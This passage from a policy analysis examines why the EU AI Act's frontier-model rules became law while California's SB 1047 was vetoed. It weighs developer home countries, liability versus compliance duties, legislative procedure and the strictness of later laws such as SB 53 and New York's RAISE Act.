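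If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies could defend themselves by invoking the Act's exemption for research, although Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment. They could also point out that the intrusions happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026, even though the duties already applied. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that weaknesses in a company's risk assessment or security had continued after that date.

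California could act on the same events only if a company had broken one of SB 53's specific rules, for example by ignoring its own framework's provisions on containing models during tests. New York and Illinois cannot act under their frontier AI laws until those laws take effect in January 2027.

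## Does it matter that most of the developers are American?

Perhaps the simplest explanation for why the AI Act passed and SB 1047 failed is that the EU was mostly regulating other countries' companies. If a rule delays a model or makes it more expensive to build, the developer's home country loses jobs, tax revenue and some of its lead over rivals. Other countries lose only what their residents would have gained from using the model. But the dangers the rule is meant to prevent, such as a cyberattack, can affect people in either place. The home-jurisdiction hypothesis is that governments are therefore more willing to restrain foreign developers than their own.

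If the hypothesis is right, the EU institutions would accept strict duties for the most capable models, while the French government would resist them once they threatened Mistral. California would be the hardest state in which to pass a frontier law, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Passing one would be easier in New York, where legislators have no such companies to protect. The US federal government would oppose strict rules at home and defend American developers against rules written abroad.

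### Where the developers are

Epoch AI published a list of 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. This section groups their 12 developers by headquarters location, but counts Google DeepMind under its American owner.

| Home country | Developers above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI) | 26 | 2 (Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4) |
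| China | 3 (ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai) | 4 | 0 |
| France | 1 (Mistral) | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 (Aramco) | 1 | 0 |

The list stops in mid-2025, and many of its figures are rough because developers rarely disclose their training compute. Where Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 on this list, but its May 2026 count put GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 above 10^26. Newer models do not always exceed that level. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. But every model above 10^26 in either count is American.

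Later data are similar. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg used Epoch AI's figures up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found no EU-based developer that had reached SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. Europe has a larger share of smaller models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes 45 of the known large-scale models to the EU and over half to the United States. The AI Act's basic duties therefore fall on a fair number of European companies, while its systemic-risk duties fall mostly on American ones.

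### Europe: a partial fit

The 2023 negotiations partly support the hypothesis. France and Germany, which had Mistral and Aleph Alpha to protect, led the resistance to binding duties. Italy, which had no leading start-up of its own, also signed their joint paper, but it dropped its opposition more easily.

The hypothesis doesn't explain as well why the three governments opposed a separate tier for the largest models, which would have spared their own start-ups. Besides the fear that customers would trust exempt companies less, Epoch AI's estimates suggest another possible reason. Mistral released two models in 2024, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If these estimates are right, the upper tier would have spared Mistral for only a few months, and a French government that expected the company to grow had reason to dislike both tiers.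 However, the estimates are imprecise, and the first is so close to the threshold that the model may have been below it.

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano go further and claim that EU industrial planners wanted to slow AI development so that Europe could catch up with the United States and China. They call this motive "well-known" and point to earlier EU rules aimed at American platforms. But the AI Act would be an odd way to do this. It lets American developers release models without permission, does not cover models sold only outside Europe, and applies the same duties to the French developer Mistral.

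The same authors argue that economic structure alone does not explain the two outcomes. They say the EU had to act because delay might have fragmented its single market, whereas California saw no immediate harm in doing nothing. The risk of fragmentation is a good reason for having an AI Act at all, but it explains less about the frontier rules, which were not in the Commission's original proposal.

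### The American states: a poor fit

Californian politicians worried about losing the industry. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. According to Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, two members of Congress from Silicon Valley, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, suggested that the bill would stifle innovation there. Wiener answered that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any company doing business in California. He was right about the law, which makes the threat to leave less convincing, though a company might still have expanded elsewhere out of irritation or caution.

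Newsom's veto message did not give protecting local companies as a reason for the veto. His stated reasons are weak evidence of whether that was a motive, since a governor who wanted to protect local companies would probably not say so.

The legislature's behaviour is much harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. California had the most to lose, yet its legislature passed SB 1047, the strictest frontier bill discussed here, by large majorities. Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, which regulates the same companies. Their headquarters had not moved and the content of the legislation had changed, so location cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

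The hypothesis might still hold in a weaker form, where a government regulates its own developers but chooses duties that burden them little. If so, we would expect states without frontier developers to go further than California, and some have. New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and Illinois requires annual audits. CSIS describes a pending Michigan bill that would also require audits. It would apply to developers that spent over $5 million on compute for one model and over $100 million on compute for all their models in a year, so it would cover far smaller models than SB 53 does.

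But Governor Hochul cut New York's bill back to roughly the text of California's SB 53, although New York had much less to lose. A Massachusetts bill also follows SB 53 and leaves outside audits optional. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which SB 53 became the benchmark once it passed and legislators elsewhere moved towards it. This explains the New York and Massachusetts bills better than the location of the companies does.

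The US federal government best fits the hypothesis that governments favor their own country's developers. The Trump administration has fought both state frontier laws and European digital rules, and its June 2026 framework for testing models before release is voluntary. But that month it was also willing to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, so being American does not protect a developer from its own government once officials see a national security threat.

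Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Apart from the EU, none of them has a binding duty for developers to evaluate their models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the whole sample are in binding law, and where duties do apply, they mostly fall on the companies that use or buy AI. Having no developers of its own to protect does not seem to be enough for a government to impose duties on American and Chinese ones. It apparently also needs leverage over them, which in practice means a market they would hate to lose.

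### Do European rules travel?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU. This often happens without any action by foreign governments, because a global company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to maintain a separate product for each market. Other governments may also copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their competitors to have to comply too. The effect works through companies only if the EU market is too valuable to abandon, the EU can enforce strict rules, and the product is hard to vary by market.

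In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to spread beyond Europe, both through companies following them elsewhere and through other governments adopting similar rules. They thought large American technology companies were especially likely to apply the rules for high-risk systems outside Europe. They wrote before lawmakers had settled the rules for frontier models, so their argument may not fully apply to those rules.

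Much depends on whether a developer can comply in Europe alone, and Schwab and colleagues report disagreement about this. Christoph (2026) argues that an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers. Christoph contrasts this with Europe's data-protection law, which made companies rebuild their data systems, so keeping a weaker version for other markets saved them nothing. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may mean changing the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code of Practice's safety measures apply to the model, so a separate version for each market would cost too much and the Code becomes a worldwide baseline for its signatories.

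Each argument is right about some duties. A developer cannot protect a model's parameters from theft in Europe alone, and once it has tested whether a model helps with chemical weapons, the results apply everywhere. But reports to the AI Office, filters and launch dates are easy to confine to Europe. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for testing and security but weak for release. If a signatory judged a model's risks unacceptable under the Code, it could in principle keep the model out of Europe and launch it in the United States, though the written record of that judgment would be hard to explain if something went wrong.

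Some evidence suggests that companies have changed their behaviour, but the cause is unclear. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. California's requirement to publish a framework took effect in January 2026 and European enforcement began in August, so either could have prompted the work. Meta had refused to sign the European Code, so California's law is a more likely cause in its case.

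CSIS doubts that American legislators copied the EU. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first influential text on frontier models, and it set a threshold of 10^26. Most state bills took that figure from the order, which EU negotiators also used as a reference point. Many of the same people then worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing a working group for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report Newsom had commissioned. The same civil society groups, sometimes with the same funders, took part in both processes, and the same few companies lobbied in both.

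Shared experts are a more convincing explanation for why the texts look alike than Lee-Makiyama and Lozano's claim that SB 1047 was inspired by the AI Act. A bill copied from Europe would hardly have contained a shutdown requirement and duties for owners of computing clusters, which European legislators never considered. But shared experts cannot explain why one text became law and another did not, since Bengio backed both SB 1047 and the Code.

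### Regulating from a distance

The EU could have made a licence a condition of sale, and it can fine a company based on its worldwide turnover. Schwab and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about the EU when they say that governments without a frontier developer must deal with companies they "cannot license or tax". The EU's power over these companies does have other practical limits.

It matters partly because the Commission can demand a model's parameters and source code but cannot send officials to search a data centre in Texas. If a developer refuses, the Commission can only impose a fine or restrict sales. Foreign companies have been replying to the Commission, however. In October 2026 it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer's own government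 may be a bigger obstacle. The American directive of June 2026 barred anyone who was not a US citizen, which on its face would have included most of the AI Office's testers.

A developer can also leave the EU market, or threaten to leave, as Sam Altman briefly did in 2023. Leaving would be expensive because Europe is a large market, but European businesses would also suffer if they lost models that their American competitors could still use. Europe would still be at risk, because someone elsewhere could use the model to attack a European hospital, and the Commission would have lost most of its authority over the developer. A recall, the Commission's harshest measure, would not remove the danger either, because it stops supply only within the EU.

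Trade retaliation weakens the hypothesis because it brings the cost of restraining a foreign company back to Europe. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported. If the US answered a decision about OpenAI with tariffs, a German carmaker could end up paying for it. European governments would then have to consider their own jobs and tax revenue, which under the hypothesis they don't have to do when they regulate foreign companies.

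The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, concludes that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. He also says that the AI Act has been delayed repeatedly, but this is a poor argument about the frontier rules, which kept their dates while the rules on uses slipped. His warning about enforcement is stronger. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent American developers requests for information, with very little consequence for Europe. A large fine or a recall would be a much better test of whether Europe can withstand the consequences of restraining them.

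## Did companies oppose liability more than compliance duties?

Another explanation for the two outcomes is that SB 1047 threatened developers with liability, while the AI Act gave them compliance duties. On this account, companies can accept a rule that requires them to test a model and publish the results, but will fight one that lets a court hold them responsible for a catastrophe.

A developer knows roughly what compliance will cost in testers, lawyers and auditors, and that cost is the same whether or not anything goes wrong. But liability grows with the harm and depends on what a court later decides was reasonable.

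Suppose that compliance costs a developer $30 million a year, and that a demanding auditor could push this to $45 million. Suppose also that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that does $10 billion of damage. If a court would then have a 50 per cent chance of finding the developer careless and making it pay for everything, the expected cost of liability is:

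0.001 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $5 million a year

With these invented figures, liability costs less than compliance. But nobody knows the chance of a disaster precisely. If it is 1 in 100, the expected cost of liability is $50 million a year. In the year of the disaster, the company may owe more than 300 times its normal compliance budget. The example ignores legal fees and insurance, and it assumes that the company can pay. A start-up with $1 billion of assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected cost is at most $500,000 a year and liability gives it less reason to be careful.

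SB 1047 combined liability with compliance duties. It capped civil penalties at a share of the model's computing cost, and Government Technology's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations* pointed out that it gave private citizens no right to sue. Developers' open-ended exposure was to damages under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Wiener argued that developers would probably face liability for a catastrophe even without the bill. The bill would have given courts a clearer standard for judging how careful a developer had been.

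### What the letters objected to

The table sorts the main objections in letters from companies and their allies. The entries for Meta, Google and the start-up funder Y Combinator are based on passages quoted in the press.

| Author | Timing | Liability | Duties | Thresholds | A state acting at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After the August amendments | Not mentioned | No particular duty criticised | Not mentioned | **Main objection** |
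| Anthropic, first letter | Before | **Favoured** after a catastrophe | State enforcement before harm; customer checks; 72-hour incident reports | Accepted, with a cost floor for fine-tuning | No objection |
| Meta | Before | For other people's use of its models | Tests for which no standards exist | None quoted | None quoted |
| Google | Before | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted | General warning about California's appeal to developers |
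| Andreessen Horowitz | Before | Civil and criminal | Audits, certification, shutdown | Too low and liable to shift | Constitutional objections |
| Y Combinator and start-up founders | Before | Jail for failing to foresee misuse | Vague wording | None quoted | None quoted |
| California Chamber of Commerce and allies | After | "Untenable" risks | Customer checks, shutdown | Measure size instead of capability | Preferred a national approach |

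OpenAI's letter fits the liability explanation poorly. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that weapons risks were a matter of national security and that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It supported the aim of releasing models safely, and it never used the word "liability". Wiener replied that the letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. OpenAI's stated argument would apply equally to a state law that imposed only paperwork requirements, though the company may have had other reasons that it left out of a public letter.

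Meta objected to both liability and compliance duties. It argued that developers would stop giving their software away if they had to answer for everything others did with it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). It also wrote that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought the real objection was to liability. "Liability is alien to tech," he told The Markup. But Gandhi was an advocate guessing at his opponents' motives, and The Markup's article reported that opponents mainly stressed testing requirements and compliance costs.

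The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) used the word "liability" loosely. Its letter of 2 August has a heading saying that SB 1047 "creates new civil liability", but the points underneath are mostly about safety protocols, annual reviews, audits and the attorney general's penalties, which are compliance duties and the sanctions for breaking them. Counting how often companies complained of "liability" would therefore overstate how much they feared lawsuits over a disaster.

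The firm's one argument about tort law itself was that SB 1047 would have expanded developers' exposure, because contracts govern most software and Californian courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss where a contract exists. This argument is less persuasive for the harms the bill covered, because mass casualties are not a financial loss and the victims of an attack would seldom have a contract with the company whose model helped the attacker.

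Other opponents described the bill as harsher than it was. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared developers to engine makers held "automatically liable" for any dangerous car someone later builds. The amended bill required reasonable care and covered only harm that the developer's own model had caused or materially enabled. Brookings noted in an article on misrepresentations of the bill that even the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" expressly did not mean full certainty.

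In the same document, the Chamber asked a better question: is it ever reasonable for a developer to release a model if it cannot rule out that a stranger will modify it and cause a catastrophe? The bill left the answer to the courts. Two other trade bodies, SIIA and CTA (2024), complained of "perpetually uncertain liability", and a standard of reasonable care does work that way. But compliance rules can be uncertain too. NetChoice (2024), another trade group, argued that it would be difficult or impossible to determine the "average market price" of computing, which the bill used to decide whether a model was covered.

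### Who can prevent misuse?

Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for accidents caused by drivers who had modified their cars. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, answered in the same newspaper story that a carmaker is responsible when its seat belts fail. The disagreement is about how much a developer can do to stop others from misusing its model.

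In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that a laptop's maker is rightly not responsible when a terrorist uses it to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent this. An AI model can in principle be trained to refuse, so Anthropic argued that its developer should investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

The argument is strongest for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can filter requests and close accounts. It is weaker for a developer like Meta, whose models anyone could download and retrain. A mid-2024 California State Assembly analysis of the bill cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text from which a model learns. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning could begin to change its models' behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000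 tokens. Yet the original developer would have stayed responsible until somebody fine-tuned the model with nearly a third of the original computing power. According to the analysis, it was doubtful that the developer could guarantee safety across that range.

Because companies release their models differently, the same liability rule would have cost Meta more than Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in open-source developers, had a similar reason to dislike it. These differences explain the split over liability better than a general aversion to lawsuits does.

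### The company that preferred liability

Anthropic's July letter contradicts the claim that developers in general objected to liability more than to compliance duties. Anthropic did not support the bill at the time, chiefly because it would have let the state penalise a company before any harm had occurred. The company argued that safety testing was too new for officials to know which measures worked. Its own safety framework had taken months to draft and still proved ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product.

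Anthropic proposed that developers choose what their safety protocols contain and publish them. Before a catastrophe, the state would mainly check that developers had published their protocols, followed them and told the truth about them. It would otherwise intervene only if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened and a weakness in the protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

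The letter added that liability should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril". As the expected-cost example shows, a company that puts the chance of disaster at one in a million should expect liability to cost it almost nothing and see testing duties as a waste of money. Yet Andreessen Horowitz and Meta did not favour liability over testing duties. They may have feared the cost of defending lawsuits, or being blamed in court for other people's acts, more than catastrophe itself.

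The August amendments moved the bill towards Anthropic's proposal, and Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer changing its position as a result. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. One benefit it cited was the link between liability and the quality of a company's protocol. Its remaining concerns were mandatory audits, the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, and duties such as the 72-hour deadline. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, which is a stronger position than Anthropic took in its letter.

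Anthropic also agreed with OpenAI that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. The two companies therefore reached opposite conclusions about a state law, and their public disagreement was not about liability.

Even after the amendments, the Chamber of Commerce wrote that no amount of clarification could fix the bill. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto and listed liability among its objections, along with customer checks and shutdown requirements.

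### SB 53 and RAISE without the duty of care

SB 53 is a rough test of whether companies opposed liability more than compliance duties, because it regulated the same companies in the same state without an enforceable duty of care. Anthropic supported the bill outright. The Chamber of Commerce had called SB 1047 beyond repair, but its position on SB 53 was to oppose the bill unless it was amended, according to the California State Assembly. The technology trade groups TechNet and CCIA took the same position. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress remained opposed.

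Opposition to SB 53 was softer than to SB 1047, which fits the view that companies objected mainly to liability. But SB 53 also dropped the ban on release, the shutdown requirement and the customer checks, so the comparison cannot show which change reduced opposition. The concessions made during SB 53's passage are evidence against the liability explanation. The bill no longer included liability, but critics still objected to its duties, and legislators responded by removing the audits, cutting the maximum penalty and excusing false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

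OpenAI's position hardly changed. It wrote to Newsom that AI companies should have to comply only with federal standards, according to the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. This is what one would expect if its 2024 letter was sincere.

SB 53 is also much like Anthropic's July 2024 proposal. Each developer chooses the content of its own framework, no new agency supervises it, and the normal deadline for reporting an incident is the 15 days Anthropic had requested. But SB 53 lacks the proposal's shared liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic had warned in August 2024 that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53's civil penalties only partly address that problem.

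Opposition to New York's RAISE Act is weak evidence of whether companies objected more to liability than to compliance duties. The super PAC Leading the Future, whose donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the act's author, Alex Bores, even though the final version is a disclosure law. But the bill he got through the legislature also banned the release of certain models, so the campaign does not show which provision the donors disliked.

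### Europe dropped one liability law and kept another

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims prove that someone's fault in developing or using an AI system had injured them. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Six months later, the AI Act's duties for GPAI developers took effect on schedule.

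This pattern fits the liability explanation less well than it first appears, because in 2024 the EU had adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that is in one respect stricter than the proposal it abandoned. A claimant must show that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the developer of a defective component can also be liable. It does not cap compensation. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

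The new directive is also narrower in that it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A company could not use it to recover profits lost because an AI agent wrecked its systems. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The largest developers will still face both compliance duties and strict liability in the same market. The directive replaced a 1985 law and covers ordinary products such as toasters as well as chatbots, which probably made it easier to pass than a liability bill written for a handful of AI companies.

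### From imposing liability to limiting it

If developers feared liability above all, they should want laws that protect them from it. A liability shield bars some lawsuits against companies that meet set conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from certain civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI tools, if the developers publish information about how the models work and where they fail. The shield would not cover reckless conduct, and it addresses professional mistakes more than the disasters in SB 1047.

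The broader federal proposals of 2026 were less definite. According to the National Law Review, the White House framework of March pointed towards a clearer division of responsibility between AI developers and deployers but left the hardest liability questions open. The American Leadership in AI Act, a bipartisan package introduced in April, did not settle those questions either. A clearer division could shield developers if it moved liability to the businesses that use their models.

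Those businesses may want the opposite. Lau and colleagues reported that in November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules, mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt dangerous models. A hospital or bank that builds on someone else's model has an obvious interest in not being the only defendant.

### Resistance to duties that create no liability

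Companies have also fought rules that gave victims no right to sue. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. In 2023 Microsoft asked European lawmakers to remove references to independent experts, and opponents of SB 53 got its audit requirement removed.

Liability could still explain the opposition here, because compliance documents can become evidence. A plaintiff's lawyer could use an audit report that warned of the weakness that led to a disaster. But the same risk would give companies a reason to resist published safety frameworks, and most of the large developers wrote those before any law required them.

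Companies resisted giving outsiders the power to decide that their precautions were inadequate more consistently than they resisted liability itself. Auditors and state officials can use that power before any harm occurs and without a lawsuit, while a court uses it after a disaster. Meta objected to both kinds of judgement. Anthropic was willing to face the court but wary of the officials and auditors, and OpenAI publicly objected only to the state. Liability was part of the opposition to SB 1047, and it probably mattered most to companies whose models others could download and change, but it does not explain the letters as a whole.

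## Did the way laws are made in Brussels and Sacramento decide the outcome?

Newsom could veto SB 1047 after both houses of the legislature had passed it, while no single person could veto the AI Act. But the two texts were most at risk at different stages, and the same Californian procedure produced SB 53 a year later, so the veto doesn't show that the European procedure was easier.

### One signature or many votes

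A Californian bill needs a majority in each house, and then the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature. According to CalMatters (2024), Newsom vetoed about 16 per cent of the roughly 1,200 bills the legislature passed in 2024, though SB 1047 was much more contested than the average bill.

California's legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each house, but has not done so since 1979. CalMatters found that nearly all of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds support. The obstacle to an override is usually political. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, said legislators who override a governor can expect him to veto more of their own bills.

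SB 1047 did not pass with enough votes to override the governor's veto. An override takes 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records final votes for the bill from 30 senators but only 48 Assembly members. Fifteen Assembly members had not voted, and at least six of them would have had to publicly oppose the governor.

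The AI Act had to get through a trilogue, which Kaminski and Selbst compare to a conference between the two houses of Congress, except that three institutions must agree. The Council then had to approve it by a qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. But according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, at least four states must oppose a law to block it, whatever their populations. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, but they needed a fourth state to block the Act.

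Austria could have been the fourth country to oppose the Act. In the weeks before the ambassadors voted in February 2024, it was also hinting at opposition, though over data protection, according to OODA Loop, a security and technology news site. Austria could therefore have helped defeat the rules for frontier models while objecting to something else. It instead put its concerns in a written statement, as Bertuzzi reports, and the vote was unanimous. The European Parliament approved the Act in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

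The three governments had more power before the December deal than the voting rule suggests. They could not have blocked the Act alone, but in late November the Spanish presidency was offering Parliament nothing firmer than codes of conduct. A presidency has good reason to avoid a deal that the three largest member states reject.

Parliament had leverage over the governments because it could refuse a law it considered too weak. Even Axel Voss, who had criticised earlier plans for covering too much, wrote of the three governments' paper, "We cannot accept [their] proposal on foundation models" (Fortune). If the talks had collapsed, the governments would have lost the whole Act. California's legislature had no such leverage over Newsom. His veto of SB 1047 blocked only that bill, and he signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the same month.

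The AI Act was in most danger while the EU institutions were still negotiating it, whereas SB 1047 was in most danger after the legislature had passed it. A Californian governor's staff can bargain while legislators are still amending a bill, but the governor can only accept or veto the final text. In New York, Governor Hochul could also sign the RAISE bill on condition that legislators change it. If Newsom had been able to do that, California might have had something like SB 53 a year earlier.

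Lee-Makiyama and Lozano add that EU politicians can escape blame for a bad law because many institutions share the decision. The contrast with Newsom is fair, because if he had signed SB 1047, everyone would have known it was his decision. But he, Hochul and Pritzker each later signed a frontier AI law, so personal responsibility does not stop governors from signing one.

The European procedure also makes an existing law hard to weaken, because EU countries and lawmakers must both agree to the change. Talks on the Digital Omnibus in April 2026 failed after 12 hours (Foo, 2026, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*), and the two sides needed another round to reach a deal in May.

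### Part of a larger law

The frontier rules were a small part of the AI Act, which many governments wanted for other reasons. Bertuzzi reports that even in France, the economy ministry's critical line met opposition from the culture ministry, which wanted to protect copyright holders, and from the interior ministry, which was satisfied with the law enforcement exceptions. By voting against the Act, France would have given up provisions that other French ministers wanted. Newsom faced no such trade-off because SB 1047 dealt almost entirely with frontier models.

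Bundling the frontier rules with other provisions also exposed them to disputes over those provisions, as the Austrian case shows. And a large law protects an unpopular provision only if nobody can remove that provision. European governments had to accept or reject the AI Act as a whole, but American senators could vote separately on the moratorium on state AI laws, so including it in a large budget bill did not protect it.

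Colorado's 2024 AI Act is further evidence that breadth alone does not protect a law. It covered decisions in eight fields, from education to legal services, but Bowen and Lölfing's *Patchwork vs Framework* describes the law that replaced it as significantly narrower. California's SB 53, which covers only frontier models, remained in force.

Bundling frontier rules with the rest of the AI Act is a good explanation of why reluctant European governments finally voted for it. The lack of bundling doesn't explain SB 1047's failure well, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 were also separate frontier bills and all three became law.

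### Details left for later

Kaminski and Selbst call the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law built around softer technical standards. They warn that this design threatens the law's substance and legitimacy. But the design probably made agreement easier. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission still had to issue about 20 pieces of secondary legislation after the ambassadors' vote, and governments would send national experts to work in the AI Office. A government that had lost in December could hope to win something back later. Enforcement against frontier developers was also more than two years away.

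SB 1047 would also have left some decisions to a state agency, which would have written the rules for auditors and could have changed the compute threshold. But the bill itself set out its most contested requirements, the ban on release and the shutdown capability, whereas the AI Act left its most contested question, how much risk a developer may accept, to the drafters of a voluntary code.

The later state laws support this explanation. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, and Illinois postponed its audits until 2028. But letting companies define their own duties also makes a law milder, so these cases cannot show whether delegation itself helped. The RAISE Act is a partial exception because it lets a new state office write rules, which could make the law stricter. Vague wording can also hurt a bill, as Hochul's objection to the original RAISE text shows.

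### A whole market or one state

The EU could make one law for 27 countries, and its largest members had a reason to want one. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano argue that France and Germany prefer binding common rules because Sweden, Ireland or Estonia could otherwise attract foreign investment with looser ones. They point to the American internet companies that set up in Ireland partly because of its flexible approach to EU privacy rules. This helps explain why France and Germany wanted an AI Act, although they preferred a code of conduct for frontier models.

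California could not offer companies the same uniformity, and Congress could override its law at any time. Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom about the bill in August 2024, and OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should handle frontier models. Newsom rejected that argument in his veto message, writing "I disagree" in response to those who said California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI.

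Newsom's later actions support what he wrote. In September 2024 there was no serious federal bill to override SB 1047. In 2025, while the White House and its allies in Congress were trying to override state AI laws, he signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act. If fear of Washington had decided these cases, both governors should have been more cautious in 2025 than Newsom was in 2024. White House pressure does seem to have mattered in Utah, but Republicans run that state.

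### Before the mood changed

CSIS notes that in 2023 OpenAI was publicly calling for powerful models to be licensed, and governments were gathering for the first AI safety summit. By 2025 the US federal government was fighting state AI laws, and the international summits had turned to investment and adoption. EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023 and might have failed if they had taken much longer.

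Opinion in Europe was already divided, however. That month President Macron said it was "not a good idea" to regulate AI more than countries such as the United States did, according to Akin's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position*. On 27 December Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, called the agreed hurdles for large models unfair to new entrants.

The dates also fit SB 1047 poorly. Newsom vetoed it only nine months after the European deal, while President Biden's executive order on AI safety was still in force. Most of the change that CSIS describes came after Trump took office in January 2025, and the three state frontier laws and the EU's Code of Practice came later still. Weaker political support for regulation may have made those state laws milder than they would have been in 2023, but it did not prevent them.

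### What the texts required

The remaining explanation is that the AI Act passed and SB 1047 failed because the Act required less of frontier developers. CSIS interprets the American record this way and thinks SB 1047 would probably never have been introduced in Europe.

"Milder" must be defined independently of which texts became law. The AI Act is stricter than SB 1047 in its scope and its fines for large companies. But SB 1047 had rules, absent from the Act, that interfere directly with a developer's control of its model, above all an express ban on unreasonably risky releases. If "milder" means lacking such rules, the record is consistent. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained the ban, and Hochul agreed to sign New York's bill only if its ban was removed. The AI Act, SB 53 and SB 315 have no express ban, and all became law.

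The two American comparisons are the strongest evidence because so much else stayed the same. California had the same governor, bill author and companies in 2024 and 2025. In New York, the governor and the legislature changed the text of a single bill.

One objection is that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after the August 2024 amendments made it milder. Another is that his veto message did not mention the ban. He objected to selecting models by size and cost regardless of their use, but he later signed SB 53, which does much the same, so that objection cannot have been decisive on its own. He may have been reassured that SB 53 drew on the work of experts he had chosen, and that would have little to do with how strict the bill was.

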